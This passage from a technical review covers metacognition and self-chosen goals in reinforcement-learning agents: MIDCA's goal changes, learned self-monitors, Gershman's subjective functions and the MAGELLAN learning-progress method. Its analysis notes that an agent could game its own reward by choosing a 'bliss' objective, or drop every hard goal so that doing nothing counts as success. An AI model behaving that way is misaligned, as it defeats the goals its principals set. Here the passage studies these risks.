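The sophisticated loop did best overall, about 7% better than no loop. Its gains were much larger after reversals, although the sensitive loop sometimes did even better there. A learner that avoids half the grid has little evidence about what has changed there, so it can underestimate the problem and choose too mild a repair. The two exploring learners gave up reward early but were ahead by the end, so their ranking depends on how long the experiment runs.

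These results show that a monitor that needs little computation can help a simple learner through an abrupt change. However, the designers chose every threshold by hand, and rewards in this world did not vary at random, so violations were easier to recognise than they would be in a busy office building. Anderson and colleagues found that two other learning algorithms coped with the changes much as Q-learning did, and inferred that the loop would help them as much.

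The grid is also relevant to how agents set priorities, because its two corners act as implied goals. After a reversal, the learner should switch from one to the other. The loop loosens or erases the old policy, and ordinary Q-learning then finds the better corner, so the loop itself doesn't choose between the goals. Anderson and colleagues mention that an agent unable to fix a problem could ask for help or work on something else, but none of the learners on the grid could do either.

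*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a similar, more recent loop in which the agent keeps a running measure of trust in its own learning. Trust falls quickly when learning becomes unstable and recovers slowly, and limits on further learning relax only as trust recovers. Like the 2,000-step wait in the older design, this prevents the agent from resuming at full speed after a brief stable period.

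### Changing the goal instead of the policy

If the lift is broken and the ramp is closed, relearning will not get a parcel to door 14. The robot would do better to adopt a new goal, such as leaving the parcel at the reception desk. MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture, can change goals in this way. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes its first complete metacognitive cycle.

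MIDCA's object level works with explicit symbols and plans, unlike the Q-learner, which uses a table of values. The object level perceives the world, interprets what it perceives, checks whether its current goals are met, selects new ones if they are, plans and acts. After each of these phases, the meta level examines a trace, a record that alternates between the agent's mental states and the mental actions that connect them. Each mental state lists the agent's current goal, its other goals, its current plan and four other items, including any explanations it has produced.

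The meta level compares this trace with expectations about reasoning. One expectation is that an agent with a goal before the planning phase will have a plan afterwards, so a missing plan is an anomaly. This is monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense, because the trace describes the agent's own reasoning.

One of MIDCA's test problems shows how an anomaly leads to a new goal. The agent builds towers, earning a point for each block and another for each joint it secures with mortar. A four-block tower is worth 7 points with mortar and 4 without. Suppose the agent's goal is a mortared four-block tower, which needs three pieces of mortar, but only one is available. The agent selects the goal, but its planner finds no solution.

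The trace now contains a selected goal with no plan after it. The meta level detects this anomaly and adopts the goal of giving the object level an achievable goal. Its one-step plan is to replace the relation "stands on, with mortar" in the original goal with the more general "stands on". The object level then selects the revised goal, finds a plan and builds an ordinary tower. MIDCA's developers call this operation generalisation. Other operations create a goal, drop one or pass one to another agent.

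The developers ran 260 versions of the problem with different numbers of goals and amounts of mortar. When there was enough mortar, agents with and without goal change did equally well. When mortar was scarce, the agent that could change its goals scored higher, and the one with fixed goals sometimes scored nothing. This is to be expected, because the scoring rule gives points for plain towers that an agent with fixed goals never tries to build.

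An agent can change its goals without a meta level. The developers point out that a designer could write a rule into the planner to check the supply of mortar and choose the type of tower accordingly. That would avoid the failed planning attempt, but the designer would have to put knowledge about each shortage into the planner. With a meta level, the general expectation that planning produces a plan covers many causes of failure, although someone still has to supply the list of permissible goal changes.

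That list matters to whoever set the original goal. Simon's "good enough" condition lets an agent stop early when a result is acceptable, whereas MIDCA can change what counts as success before it starts. The person at door 14 may not agree that leaving a parcel at reception serves the same purpose. At the extreme, an agent that can drop any goal it finds difficult could drop them all, and doing nothing would then count as success. For this reason, MIDCA's developers advise using such operations with caution.

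In a 2021 example from Cox and colleagues, a gardening agent has to kill invasive plants and preserve native ones, but its model of spraying doesn't include herbicide killing plants in neighbouring squares. When it sprays a weed, a native plant dies. The object level detects the loss but cannot explain it, and the missing explanation appears in the trace as an anomaly. The meta level retrieves a stored pattern that attributes such failures to incomplete knowledge of an action. It then sets a goal to learn more about spraying, and a rule-learning program adds the missing effect to the agent's model.

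With the repaired knowledge, the agent can now reject the goal of removing a weed if doing so would kill a native plant. In two experiments with 2,000 random gardens each, the learning agent achieved more of its goals than a standard planner. The gap was smaller when 40% of the plants were invasive than when 25% were, because fewer native plants then stood next to weeds.

The standard planner could neither learn nor reason about its goals, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of metacognition from the benefit of learning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to compare their agent with one that learns without metacognition, because they regard deliberate learning as metacognitive in itself. Their meta level also handled only one goal at a time, with very short plans. Across the wider field, *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) found that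 about a third of the architectures it surveyed supported metacognition, but that researchers had demonstrated its usefulness only in limited domains.

### Monitors that the agent has to learn

In both the metacognitive loop and MIDCA, designers write the expectations and specify what happens when results violate them. A neural network could instead learn to monitor itself. Schaeffer (2021), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Metacognition in Minds and Machines*, found a possible monitor already present in actor-critic agents, namely the critic. Designers normally use it only to help the actor learn. In Schaeffer's metacognitive actor-critic, it also flags an action as a mistake if the action's estimated value is lower than the value of the state:

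Q(s, a) − V(s) < 0

The metacognitive loop detects a problem only after disappointing rewards, but the critic can check an action without outside feedback. This works because judging one action is easier than choosing among many, so the critic can learn things the actor hasn't yet learned. Schaeffer trained an agent to decide which of two noisy signals was the real one, and the actor chose correctly on 69% of trials. The critic flagged 48% of the wrong choices, and about 63% of the choices it flagged were wrong.

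The agent had time to consider only one action, so it didn't use the flags. With two options, reversing every flagged choice would have corrected errors on about 15% of all trials and introduced errors on about 9%, raising accuracy to roughly 75%. These numbers are calculated from Schaeffer's figures and are not experimental results, because Schaeffer left the comparison with an ordinary actor-critic to future work.

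Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, compared agents with self-monitoring to similar agents without it, which the earlier work had not done. The environment was a circular track with five sources of food and two predators. An agent gained 1 point for eating food and lost 5 for being caught. It also lost points for standing in a danger zone that periodically swept round the track. Xie measured success by the number of food items an agent ate per death.

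Each agent was a small neural network with three layers that ran at different speeds. Xie added three self-monitoring modules. The first produced a confidence score, a measure of surprise and a set of weights for attending to the layers. The second predicted the network's internal state five steps ahead. The third estimated how much was happening and adjusted the discount factor, so that the agent would put more weight on immediate rewards at eventful moments.

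In the first design, the modules' outputs were extra inputs that the network could use or ignore. Xie trained the first two modules mainly through auxiliary losses, additional error terms that teach a network something besides how to earn reward. For example, the first module's loss penalised errors in predicting the network's next internal state. The third module had no loss of its own and learned only through its effect on the policy.

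These add-on modules gave no significant benefit over 20 runs with different random seeds. In the standard environment, agents with them averaged 0.75 food items per death after 10,000 steps, and agents without them averaged 0.74. Longer training and a harder environment did not change the conclusion.

The modules had settled on nearly constant outputs. In the run that Xie examined most closely, confidence stayed around 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and surprise did not change even when the agent died. The discount factor moved only between 0.99009 and 0.99027. Xie also altered the confidence score by 0.5 during evaluation, half its range, and the agent's choice of actions barely changed. Xie's explanation is that the modules computed their outputs from the network's internal states, so they gave the policy little new information.

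Xie then built a second design in which the modules directly affected behaviour. Low confidence made the agent explore more, high surprise made the layers exchange information, and the network's prediction of its own future state became an input to the part that selects actions. Xie tested this design in a harder version of the environment, where predators alternated between fast and slow phases, 30% of the food was poisonous but looked like the rest, and observations were noisy. After 50,000 steps, the averages and standard deviations were as follows.

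| Agent | Food items per death |
|---|---|
| Larger network, no self-monitoring | 1.18 ± 0.40 |
| Modules connected to decisions | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| Original network, no self-monitoring | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| Add-on modules trained on random targets | 0.98 ± 0.30 |
| Add-on modules | 0.90 ± 0.20 |

Xie reports the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation. The connected modules beat the add-on modules with d = 0.62 and p = 0.06, so a gap this large would arise about 6% of the time if the two designs were equally good, just above the usual 5% threshold. Against the agent with no self-monitoring, the connected modules' advantage was only d = 0.15 (p = 0.67), which chance could easily explain.

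The larger network, the parameter-matched control, had no modules but about as many adjustable parameters as the agent with connected modules (roughly 38,600 against 38,400). It scored higher than the connected design, although this difference was not significant either (p = 0.40). Some or all of the connected design's improvement over the add-on design could therefore come from the extra capacity that the connections gave the policy. To settle the question, Xie suggests feeding the policy random features of the same size, but did not run that test.

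Xie concludes that self-monitoring should be part of the decision pathway. The experiments give good evidence against add-on modules, because the agents clearly didn't use them. They give much weaker evidence that a monitor within that pathway is worth having, but they could have missed a modest benefit, because a comparison between two groups of 20 runs can reliably detect only a large effect, of about d = 0.9.

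A two-dimensional version of the environment adds little evidence, because the agents hardly learned to survive in it. Xie did not test the connected design there. The add-on agents averaged 0.041 food items per death, and those without modules averaged 0.057. If each figure comes from 20 runs, as elsewhere in the paper, the gap is about three standard errors, which suggests that the unused modules somewhat reduced performance.

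The experiments also don't show whether monitoring helps an agent set priorities, because finding food and avoiding predators both contributed to one reward and the agent had no explicit goals to choose between. Xie also didn't train the confidence score to match the agent's actual success rate, as one would for an agent that must judge its competence at each of several goals. The score was nearly constant, so the experiments are a poor test of what accurate self-knowledge could do, particularly since the network was small and trained for at most 50,000 steps.

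## An agent that chooses its own reward function

MIDCA changes a goal only when its planner fails, and its designers list the permissible changes. An agent that regularly chose among goals would need a general rule for ranking them. *Subjective functions* (2025), by the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman, proposes that an agent pursue the goal that is likely to turn out better than the agent now expects. Gershman starts by asking where objective functions come from. An objective function is the measure used to judge whether a learning system is improving, such as total reward. Designers wrote the objective for nearly every agent described so far, whereas people often invent new objectives for themselves.

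Any principle for choosing objectives would itself be a higher-order objective, which seems to raise the question of how that objective is chosen. Gershman responds by defining the higher-order objective, which he calls a subjective function, in terms of the agent's own state. Two robots in the same building could then rank the same goals differently because they have learned different things. This answers only part of the question, because each agent chooses its reward function using a formula that is the same for every agent and that no agent can change.

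### Choosing goals and choosing actions

The lower level of Gershman's scheme is goal-conditioned learning, so the agent sets its reward function by choosing a goal. The reward is 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. Gershman notes that the scheme extends to richer reward functions, such as weighted sums of features, where choosing a goal means choosing the weights.

The upper level is a second decision process, the meta-MDP. Each of its states combines the current goal with the "agent state", the internal facts that the choice of goal depends on, such as the robot's value estimates. Its actions are choices of goal. After each choice, the robot acts in the building, and what it learns there changes its agent state. The subjective function is the value function of this upper process. In the metareasoning models of Lieder and colleagues, by contrast, the upper-level actions were computations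 and the goal stayed fixed.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning also has an upper level, but its choices all serve the same reward function. In the options framework, an agent selects an extended action, such as foraging in one patch of trees, and a lower-level policy carries it out. Gershman contrasts such choices with the decision to have a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding.

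### Criteria for a subjective function

In a narrow technical sense, any subjective function is as good as any other, so Gershman offers four intuitive criteria. The agent should cover a broad range of goals rather than cycle between a few. It should widen that range efficiently, by choosing goals it can achieve now and moving on once it has achieved them. The upper level should reuse computations that the lower level already performs. The function should be hard to game by self-deception, since an agent that chooses its own rewards might declare everything rewarding. Gershman's conclusion adds a fifth property, robustness to the choice of state representation, but he gives no argument for it.

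Ordinary value does not meet the first criterion, because a robot that ranked goals by value would choose the nearest one it could reach, go there, and then choose the same goal again. So reaching a goal has to remove its appeal, which Gershman calls quenching.

### Expected prediction error

His candidate is expected prediction error, written U. The value of a state is the discounted sum of future rewards, and U is the same sum with prediction errors in place of the rewards:

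U(s₀) = E[ δ₀ + γ·δ₁ + γ²·δ₂ + … ]

where δₜ = R(sₜ) + γ·V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

V̂ is the agent's estimate of the value of a state, and V is the true value under its policy. Gershman attaches rewards to states, so R(s₀) is the reward for where the agent is now. The first three terms of the sum are:

- R(s₀) + γ·V̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)
- γ·R(s₁) + γ²·V̂(s₂) − γ·V̂(s₁)
- γ²·R(s₂) + γ³·V̂(s₃) − γ²·V̂(s₂)

The estimate for s₁ appears with a plus sign in the first line and a minus sign in the second, so it cancels. The estimate for s₂ cancels in the same way, and so does every later one. What remains is the discounted sum of the rewards, minus the estimate for the starting state, plus a final estimate that γ shrinks towards zero. The average of the discounted rewards is V, so

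U = V − V̂

The terms cancel only if V̂(s₁) is the same number in both lines. Learning would change it from one line to the next, so Gershman assumes the agent freezes its estimates, or changes them only slowly, while it computes the errors. Deep reinforcement learning similarly uses a target network, a copy of the value network that the algorithm updates less often than the original.

Once the agent has chosen a goal, the frozen V̂ for its starting state is a constant, so the policy that maximises U also maximises V. The agent takes the shortest route, as an ordinary learner would. It differs from an ordinary learner in how it compares goals, because a goal whose value it already knows exactly has a U of zero, however valuable that goal is.

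Because an agent with perfect estimates would have no preferences left, Gershman also gives a mixed form:

α·V + (1 − α)·U = V − (1 − α)·V̂

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, not the learning rate of earlier sections. When α is 0, the agent follows only expected prediction error, and when α is 1, it follows only value.

### A choice between three goals

Suppose the robot has no parcels and can go to the charger, the workshop or a storeroom. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot receives a single reward of 1 on arrival. The charger is two steps away and the robot knows the route perfectly, so V and V̂ are both 0.9² = 0.81. The workshop is four steps away, so V is about 0.656. Builders have cleared the corridor to it, but the robot's estimate is still only 0.2 because it used to get stuck behind building materials there. The storeroom is locked, so its true value is 0, but the robot's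 estimate is 0.3.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U = V − V̂ | Mixed form, α = 0.5 | Mixed form once the workshop is learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Workshop | 0.656 | 0.2 | 0.456 | 0.556 | 0.328 |
| Storeroom | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The charger ranks first by value, and the workshop ranks first by expected prediction error. The mixed form ranks the workshop first until the robot has learned what the workshop is worth, and then ranks the charger first.

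Suppose the robot's estimates for the five states on the workshop route, from start to finish, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The prediction errors are then 0.07, 0.06, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.2, and their discounted sum is 0.456. Changing the last four estimates would change the individual errors but not the sum.

With the mixed form, the robot switches to the charger before it has finished learning. When α is 0.5, the charger overtakes the workshop once the workshop's estimate reaches about 0.5, well short of 0.656. If nothing else changes, the robot then chooses the charger every time, which is the repetition Gershman wanted to avoid. A smaller α postpones the switch, so at 0.1 the estimate has to reach about 0.64.

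### Anticipating a surprise

The robot needs to know V to rank the goals by U, but V is what V̂ estimates. If the robot had evidence that the workshop was worth more than 0.2, it should raise its estimate, and the expected surprise would disappear. An agent that puts everything it knows into V̂ expects a prediction error of zero for every goal. Gershman says that the upper level must anticipate which goals will bring positive errors, but he doesn't specify how. His paper contains no simulations, and he says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. Gershman Lab's *Working papers* lists the paper as submitted, and no implementation seems to have been published by October 2026.

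The robot can measure U after a journey by adding up the discounted errors. Gershman points out that this is one extreme of generalised advantage estimation, a standard method for judging whether actions turned out better than expected. The result is correct on average but can vary a lot from one journey to the next. It also goes out of date when the robot updates its estimate. If the first trip to the workshop moves the estimate halfway from 0.2 to 0.656, the total error on the next trip will be 0.228, not the 0.456 the robot recorded.

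To predict U beforehand, the agent needs information that is missing from V̂. A robot with an up-to-date floor plan could work out a route it has never driven and compare the result with its learned estimate. Another robot could keep two estimates, one updated after every step and one updated weekly, and treat the gap between them as U. That gap measures how much its estimate has recently risen, which is close to learning progress.

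An agent could also predict the errors directly. *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Parker and Sheppard, 2025) presents an algorithm that favours actions with a positive expected prediction error. Gershman considers this algorithm the closest to his own idea. It learned faster than unbiased exploration in grid worlds, classic control tasks and bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It helped most where ordinary exploration struggled to find a good policy. These results show that an agent can learn to predict positive errors well enough to benefit from them. However, the agents choose actions under a fixed reward function, so the results don't show that the same signal is good for choosing goals.

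*Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) trains a separate exploration policy to seek large errors of either sign. These errors are an unstable target because they shift as the main value network changes. To handle this, the method conditions the exploration network on the main network instead of freezing the estimates. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties* (2020) rewards exploration where the agent is uncertain about its prediction errors. This does not require knowing V, and the signal fades as the estimates improve. But uncertainty has no sign, so it could attract the robot to the locked storeroom as easily as to the workshop.

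Even if the robot could forecast U perfectly, it would still be unclear which policy to use, because V is the value under a particular policy. Under the robot's present policy, a goal it cannot yet reach has a V of 0, so its U is zero or negative. A goal that the robot knows it reaches on half its attempts has a U of zero, even if an hour's practice would make the robot reliable. This conflicts with Gershman's claim that the agent will keep selecting goals it doesn't yet know how to achieve. If V is instead the value under the best policy the robot could learn, such goals can have a high U, but the robot would have to predict the results of its own practice.

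### Prediction errors as a guide to useful tasks

Researchers have tested a measure related to expected prediction error in unsupervised environment design, where a program generates or selects training levels for a learning agent. Many of these programs favour levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. The best possible return is rarely known, so they use substitutes such as positive value loss, which *TRACED* (2025) defines as the average positive part of the prediction errors over an episode, after some smoothing.

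*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites evidence from 2024 that positive value loss correlates poorly with learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Learnability is highest when the agent solves a level half the time, and zero when it always or never solves it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing substitutes for regret fail to identify challenging levels. Their own measure did better in their experiments. It uses negative advantage, which an action has when it is worth less than the agent's estimate of the state's value.

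These findings don't refute Gershman's proposal, because positive value loss discards negative errors and U doesn't. Suppose someone answers door 14 half the time, at random, and the robot has learned to expect a reward of 0.5 there. Its errors are +0.5 and −0.5 equally often, so they average 0 and U gives the robot no reason to return. Positive value loss counts the negative errors as 0, so its average is 0.25, and it would keep sending the robot to a door where it has nothing left to learn. U avoids this problem by including negative errors, but nobody has yet shown that it picks out the goals from which an agent would learn most.

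### Self-deception

Gershman asks what would prevent an agent from choosing a reward function that makes every state infinitely rewarding. He suggests that natural selection prevents this in living things, since an animal that enjoys falling off cliffs won't survive. A robot has no such protection unless someone provides it. For this reason, other researchers who build systems that learn their own reward or loss functions usually tie the result to an outside measure of performance. Gershman instead looks for a safeguard within the subjective function. He argues that if every state were rewarding, the agent would learn to predict the reward and U would fall to zero.

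This is true in the long run. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 when the discount factor is 0.9. Before the robot has learned this, V̂ is 0 and U is 10, whereas a goal with a single reward on arrival offers at most 1, so the robot would choose bliss first. If it stores one estimate for this condition and has a learning rate of 0.1, U shrinks by 1% per step and takes about 230 steps to fall to 1.

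The mixed form is more vulnerable. With α at 0.5, permanent bliss is still worth 5 after the robot has learned to predict it, because half of its value always counts. No goal with a single reward can match that. For any α above 0, an agent that has learned the value of everything will prefer bliss to all such goals. The designer can exclude bliss by allowing only goals that end on arrival, but then the safeguard is the list of permitted goals, not the subjective function.

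An agent that underestimates itself can get the same satisfaction from an ordinary goal. If the robot's estimate for the charger were stuck at 0.3, U would be 0.51 on every trip and the charger would never lose its appeal. Normally each trip raises the estimate and the appeal fades, so Gershman's argument depends on the agent continuing to learn from its successes. In his scheme the upper level can only choose goals, so it cannot lower its expectations directly, but it might do so indirectly if practising one route made the robot forget another. The robot could then alternate between the two routes and do better than it expected each time.

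Overestimation causes the reverse problem, because the robot avoids the evidence that would correct it. The storeroom has a U of −0.3, so the robot stays away and its estimate remains too high. The robot may also never visit a goal worth 0.81 if it estimates the value at 0.9, even though no other goal is worth more. Designers often give ordinary learners high initial estimates to encourage exploration, since the agent tries each promising option until its estimate falls. Under expected prediction error, high initial estimates would discourage exploration. If every untried goal started with an estimate of 1, the first goal the robot learned would have a U of zero and all the others would have a negative U.

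An agent that sought errors of either sign would go to the storeroom and find it locked. Gershman prefers signed errors because an agent attracted to bad surprises may spend a lot of time in harmful states. For example, a robot that had underestimated the danger of a staircase would have reason to return to it.

### What the second level adds

A designer can move the boundary between agent and environment so that an internal need counts as part of the environment. A homeostatic robot's battery level, for example, can be one more variable in its state. Gershman grants that the same move works for his whole scheme, because any meta-MDP can become a single "flat" decision process if its states also include the current goal and the agent's estimates. The reward in that process is a fixed function of the larger state. On this view, the agent has one reward function throughout, and its apparent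 choice of a reward function is ordinary behaviour within the larger decision process.

Gershman claims that using two levels has a computational advantage. Suppose the building has 400 locations and the robot has three goals, with an estimate for each that can take ten values. A flat process has 400 × 3 × 10³ = 1.2 million states. With two levels, the robot plans over only 400 states once it has fixed its goal. The upper level has 3,000 states if it can leave out the robot's location, which is doubtful because U depends on the starting point.

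Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that a goal determines which differences between situations matter. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which approaching vehicles are free. If an agent can change its state representation when its goal changes, each lower-level problem may therefore be even smaller.

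This also makes Gershman's fifth property harder to accept. Suppose the robot's representation for a distant door omits battery charge, and the door is worth 0.8 with a full battery and 0 with a low one. If both cases are equally common, the robot's estimate settles at 0.4. However long it practises, the true U remains +0.4 when the battery is full and −0.4 when it is low. A robot that ignores charge at both levels will average these to zero and stop returning to the door, but one that tracks charge at the upper level will keep returning when the battery is full.

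The psychologist Amitai Shenhav has defended explicit goal selection on practical grounds. According to Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), an account of a talk he gave, someone asked whether a recurrent circuit could settle which goal governs behaviour without a separate chooser. He replied that this assumes the agent has already worked out a response to every combination of environment and goal. He thought this might be possible in Atari games, but doubted that it could cover even brushing one's teeth, which involves concurrent goals and interruptions. His reply is expert opinion rather than a test result, and it concerned policies that don't use values, whereas a flat agent could compute values too. Still, it suggests why an agent with limited memory might need two levels even though the mathematics doesn't require them.

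A disadvantage of this separation is that a robot that alternates between choosing a goal and pursuing it may persist with a poor goal, as people often do. O'Reilly and colleagues propose that people weigh benefits and drawbacks carefully while selecting a goal, but give most weight to progress once they are committed to it. If so, Gershman's third criterion may be a poor guide to human goals, because it favours using one function at both levels.

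### Evidence from people and animals

Gershman supports the theory by reinterpreting earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Several suggest that success loses its appeal. People tire of a food they have just eaten a lot of, and lottery winners are not generally happier than others. In a gambling task, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were from moment to moment. These results are consistent with quenching, but they concern how people feel about outcomes more than which goals they choose next.

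Gershman's account of rising rewards is less convincing. People often prefer wages that increase over time, even when the total is lower. He argues that this is because prediction errors roughly track the rate at which estimated value rises, so maximising them favours improvement. But the derivation of U shows that the intermediate estimates cancel. With a discount factor of 0.9, payments of 1, 2 and 3 have a value of 5.23, while payments of 3, 2 and 1 have a value of 5.61. If a person starts with the same estimate for both, U is higher for the falling sequence. If the person knows both schedules exactly, U is zero for each. The theory predicts a preference for rising wages only with a further assumption, such as that people underestimate rising sequences more than falling ones.

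Other studies illustrate what Gershman, following Chu and colleagues, calls conditional rationality, the efficient pursuit of goals that may be arbitrary. Chu and Schulz (2023) brought four- and five-year-olds into a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others reachable only by jumping. Most of the children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump. In another task, all the children told to fetch some stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those told to play followed a spiral marked on the floor. Gershman suggests that jumping and spiralling produce less predictable results, from which children learn about their own abilities. The studies show that children set themselves different goals when they play, but not that they choose those goals based on expected prediction error.

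The same idea covers adults who break odd records, such as Terry Burrows, who cleaned three office windows in 9.14 seconds, and Bruce Masters, who visited 46,495 pubs. Gershman also applies it to addiction, where people can plan skilfully to obtain a drug, for example by visiting doctors until one writes a prescription. This efficient pursuit fits the theory well, but any agent that maximises value for a fixed goal would also pursue it efficiently. Repeated drug use is harder to explain, because someone who has bought heroin every day for years knows what to expect, so U should be close to zero.

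The theory's most distinctive prediction is that an agent that overestimates its prospects should avoid finding out the truth, and one that underestimates them should seek it. People at risk of Huntington disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing, as the theory predicts. Pigeons in an experiment by Kendall (1974) instead sought information. They could choose an option that always brought food or one that brought it half the time, with a coloured light signalling the result in advance. They preferred the second option, but only when the light's colour predicted the result.

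Gershman explains the pigeons' choice by supposing that they underestimated the reward, because the delay between light and food made its size hard to judge. Pigeons make this choice mainly when the delay is long, which supports his explanation. But he infers their pessimism from the model rather than measuring it, and a theory that allows either optimism or pessimism can explain both seeking and avoiding information. A stronger test would first measure how well people expect to do at each of several goals, then compare that with how well they would actually do, and check whether they choose the goal with the largest gap between the two.

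## An agent that predicts its own competence

Gershman's agent would need to forecast how much better than expected each goal will turn out. An agent can more easily estimate how often it succeeds at a goal and whether that rate is changing. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model agent to predict both for tens of thousands of goals, and used the predictions to choose which goal it would practise next. The agent chooses among written actions and learns from its successes and failures by reinforcement learning.

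### Learning progress as a guide to practice

An agent's competence is the probability that its present policy achieves a given goal. Learning progress is the change in competence over a period of practice. If Pₜ(g) is the agent's competence at goal g after t episodes of training, its learning progress over the next k episodes is

LP(g) = Pₜ₊ₖ(g) − Pₜ(g)

Competence alone is a poor guide to what to practise. The delivery robot would waste its time at the locked storeroom if it always practised its worst goal, and at the randomly answered door if it preferred goals it achieves half the time. A robot that follows learning progress ignores both places, as well as the charger, which it reaches every time, because its learning progress is zero at all three.

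*Is this machine playing?* (2026) traces the practice of rewarding agents for prediction error or learning progress to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues in 2007. According to *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, researchers first proposed learning progress as a practical mechanism for artificial agents, and Lopes and Oudeyer later showed that following it is optimal under specific assumptions. Kaplan and Oudeyer suggested that the human brain computes it too. The theory still has no standard formula for learning progress.

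Nobody can measure future progress, so most systems use past progress instead. This assumes that if an agent's competence at a goal has just changed, more practice will change it further.

### Too many goals to test

To measure past progress, a system needs two estimates of its competence at each goal, made at different times. The direct way to get them is to pause training at intervals and test the agent on every goal. With 25,000 goals, testing each one once after every 1,000 training episodes would add 25 test episodes per training episode, and one attempt is too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

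A less demanding method is to record the outcome whenever the agent practises a goal. But an agent that spread 500,000 episodes evenly over 25,000 goals would practise each one only 20 times. These records also don't reflect transfer between goals. When the delivery robot learns to call the lift on its way to door 14, it gets better at reaching every door upstairs, but only the record for door 14 changes.

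Designers have often dealt with this by sorting goals into groups and pooling the results. Gaven and colleagues call such groups brittle. A group for the upstairs doors would give every door the same competence estimate, including one behind a locked gate. Practice on the upstairs doors would also leave the estimate for the basement unchanged, even if the robot needs the same lift to reach both. Designers also have to know the right groups before training starts.

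### How MAGELLAN estimates competence

MAGELLAN replaces these records with a function that predicts competence from the text of a goal. The agent is built on Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. The competence estimator uses the same model with its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen original. The estimator takes a description of the goal and the starting situation as input. A small network on top converts the model's internal representation of this text into a probability of success, C(g).

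After each episode, the system stores the goal and the outcome r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It trains the estimator on the latest 5,000 outcomes, giving more weight to newer ones, so as to minimise the cross-entropy:

−r·log C(g) − (1 − r)·log(1 − C(g))

If C(g), the agent's predicted probability of achieving goal g, is 0.8, the log-loss penalty is 0.22 after a success and 1.61 after a failure. The average penalty is lowest when C(g) equals the agent's true success rate on g. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so an outcome for one goal also changes the estimates for similar goals.

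To measure change, the system saves the estimator's weights at every update and keeps the last 100 versions. It then applies the oldest and newest versions to the same goal and takes the absolute difference:

ALP(g) = | C_now(g) − C_past(g) |

This quantity is the absolute learning progress. Because the system stores old estimators instead of old test results, it can calculate progress even for a goal the agent has never attempted.

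The agent then selects a goal for its next episode, either at random, with probability ε, or with probability proportional to each goal's absolute learning progress. During training, ε falls from 1 to 0.2, so the agent initially chooses every goal at random and still chooses about a fifth of them that way at the end.

Suppose the delivery robot has three goals and ε has reached 0.2. Its estimated competence has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 on the ramp, stayed at 0.9 for the charger, and fallen from 0.7 to 0.5 for the workshop. The total progress is 0.5, of which the ramp accounts for 60%. The robot therefore practises the ramp with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.547.

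| Goal | Past competence | Present competence | Absolute progress | Chance of practice | Chance if only improvement counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the ramp | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 54.7% | 86.7% |
| Reach the charger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Reach the workshop | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 38.7% | 6.7% |

The robot is forgetting how to reach the workshop, and using the absolute value of learning progress makes it return there. If only improvement counted, it would go there no more often than to the charger. Expected prediction error, which is also signed, would not make it return either. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) cites machine learning results to argue that a formula without absolute values may be suboptimal for exploration.

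### A zoo full of impossible goals

Gaven and colleagues designed a text environment, Little-Zoo, to test the method. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a starting scene of four items. The agent can go to an object, pick it up or release it, and it can carry two objects at a time. It grows a plant by bringing water to a seed. It can then feed the plant to a baby herbivore, and the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. Picking up an object takes at least 2 actions, growing a plant 4, a herbivore 7 and a carnivore 10. The agent may use about one and a half times the minimum number of actions.

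Of the 19.5 million possible combinations of goal and scene in Little-Zoo, 92% cannot be achieved. For example, the agent cannot grow a lion if the scene has no water, and it can never grow a desk. Random exploration took too long to find the learnable goals within the computing budget, so the experiments used samples in which 80% of goals were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores.

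These proportions let small estimation errors mislead the agent, because it measures progress as an absolute difference and so counts any fluctuation as progress. A sample of 25,000 goals has 20,000 impossible ones and about 25 with carnivores. If the estimate for each impossible goal drifted by 0.001, their combined progress would be 20. A real improvement of 0.3 on every carnivore goal would total only 7.5, so the agent would practise impossible goals more often than carnivore goals.

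The researchers compared MAGELLAN with random goal selection and with four existing ways of estimating progress:

| Method | How it estimates competence |
|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Stops training to test the agent on every goal |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Stops training to test the agent on a sample from each expert-defined group |
| Online-ALP | Uses practice results for each goal separately |
| EK-Online-ALP | Pools practice results within each expert-defined group |

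"EK" stands for expert knowledge. The experts put each of the four types of achievable goal in its own group and all the impossible goals in a fifth. The two EK methods therefore started with information that MAGELLAN had to learn.

### Estimating competence and choosing goals

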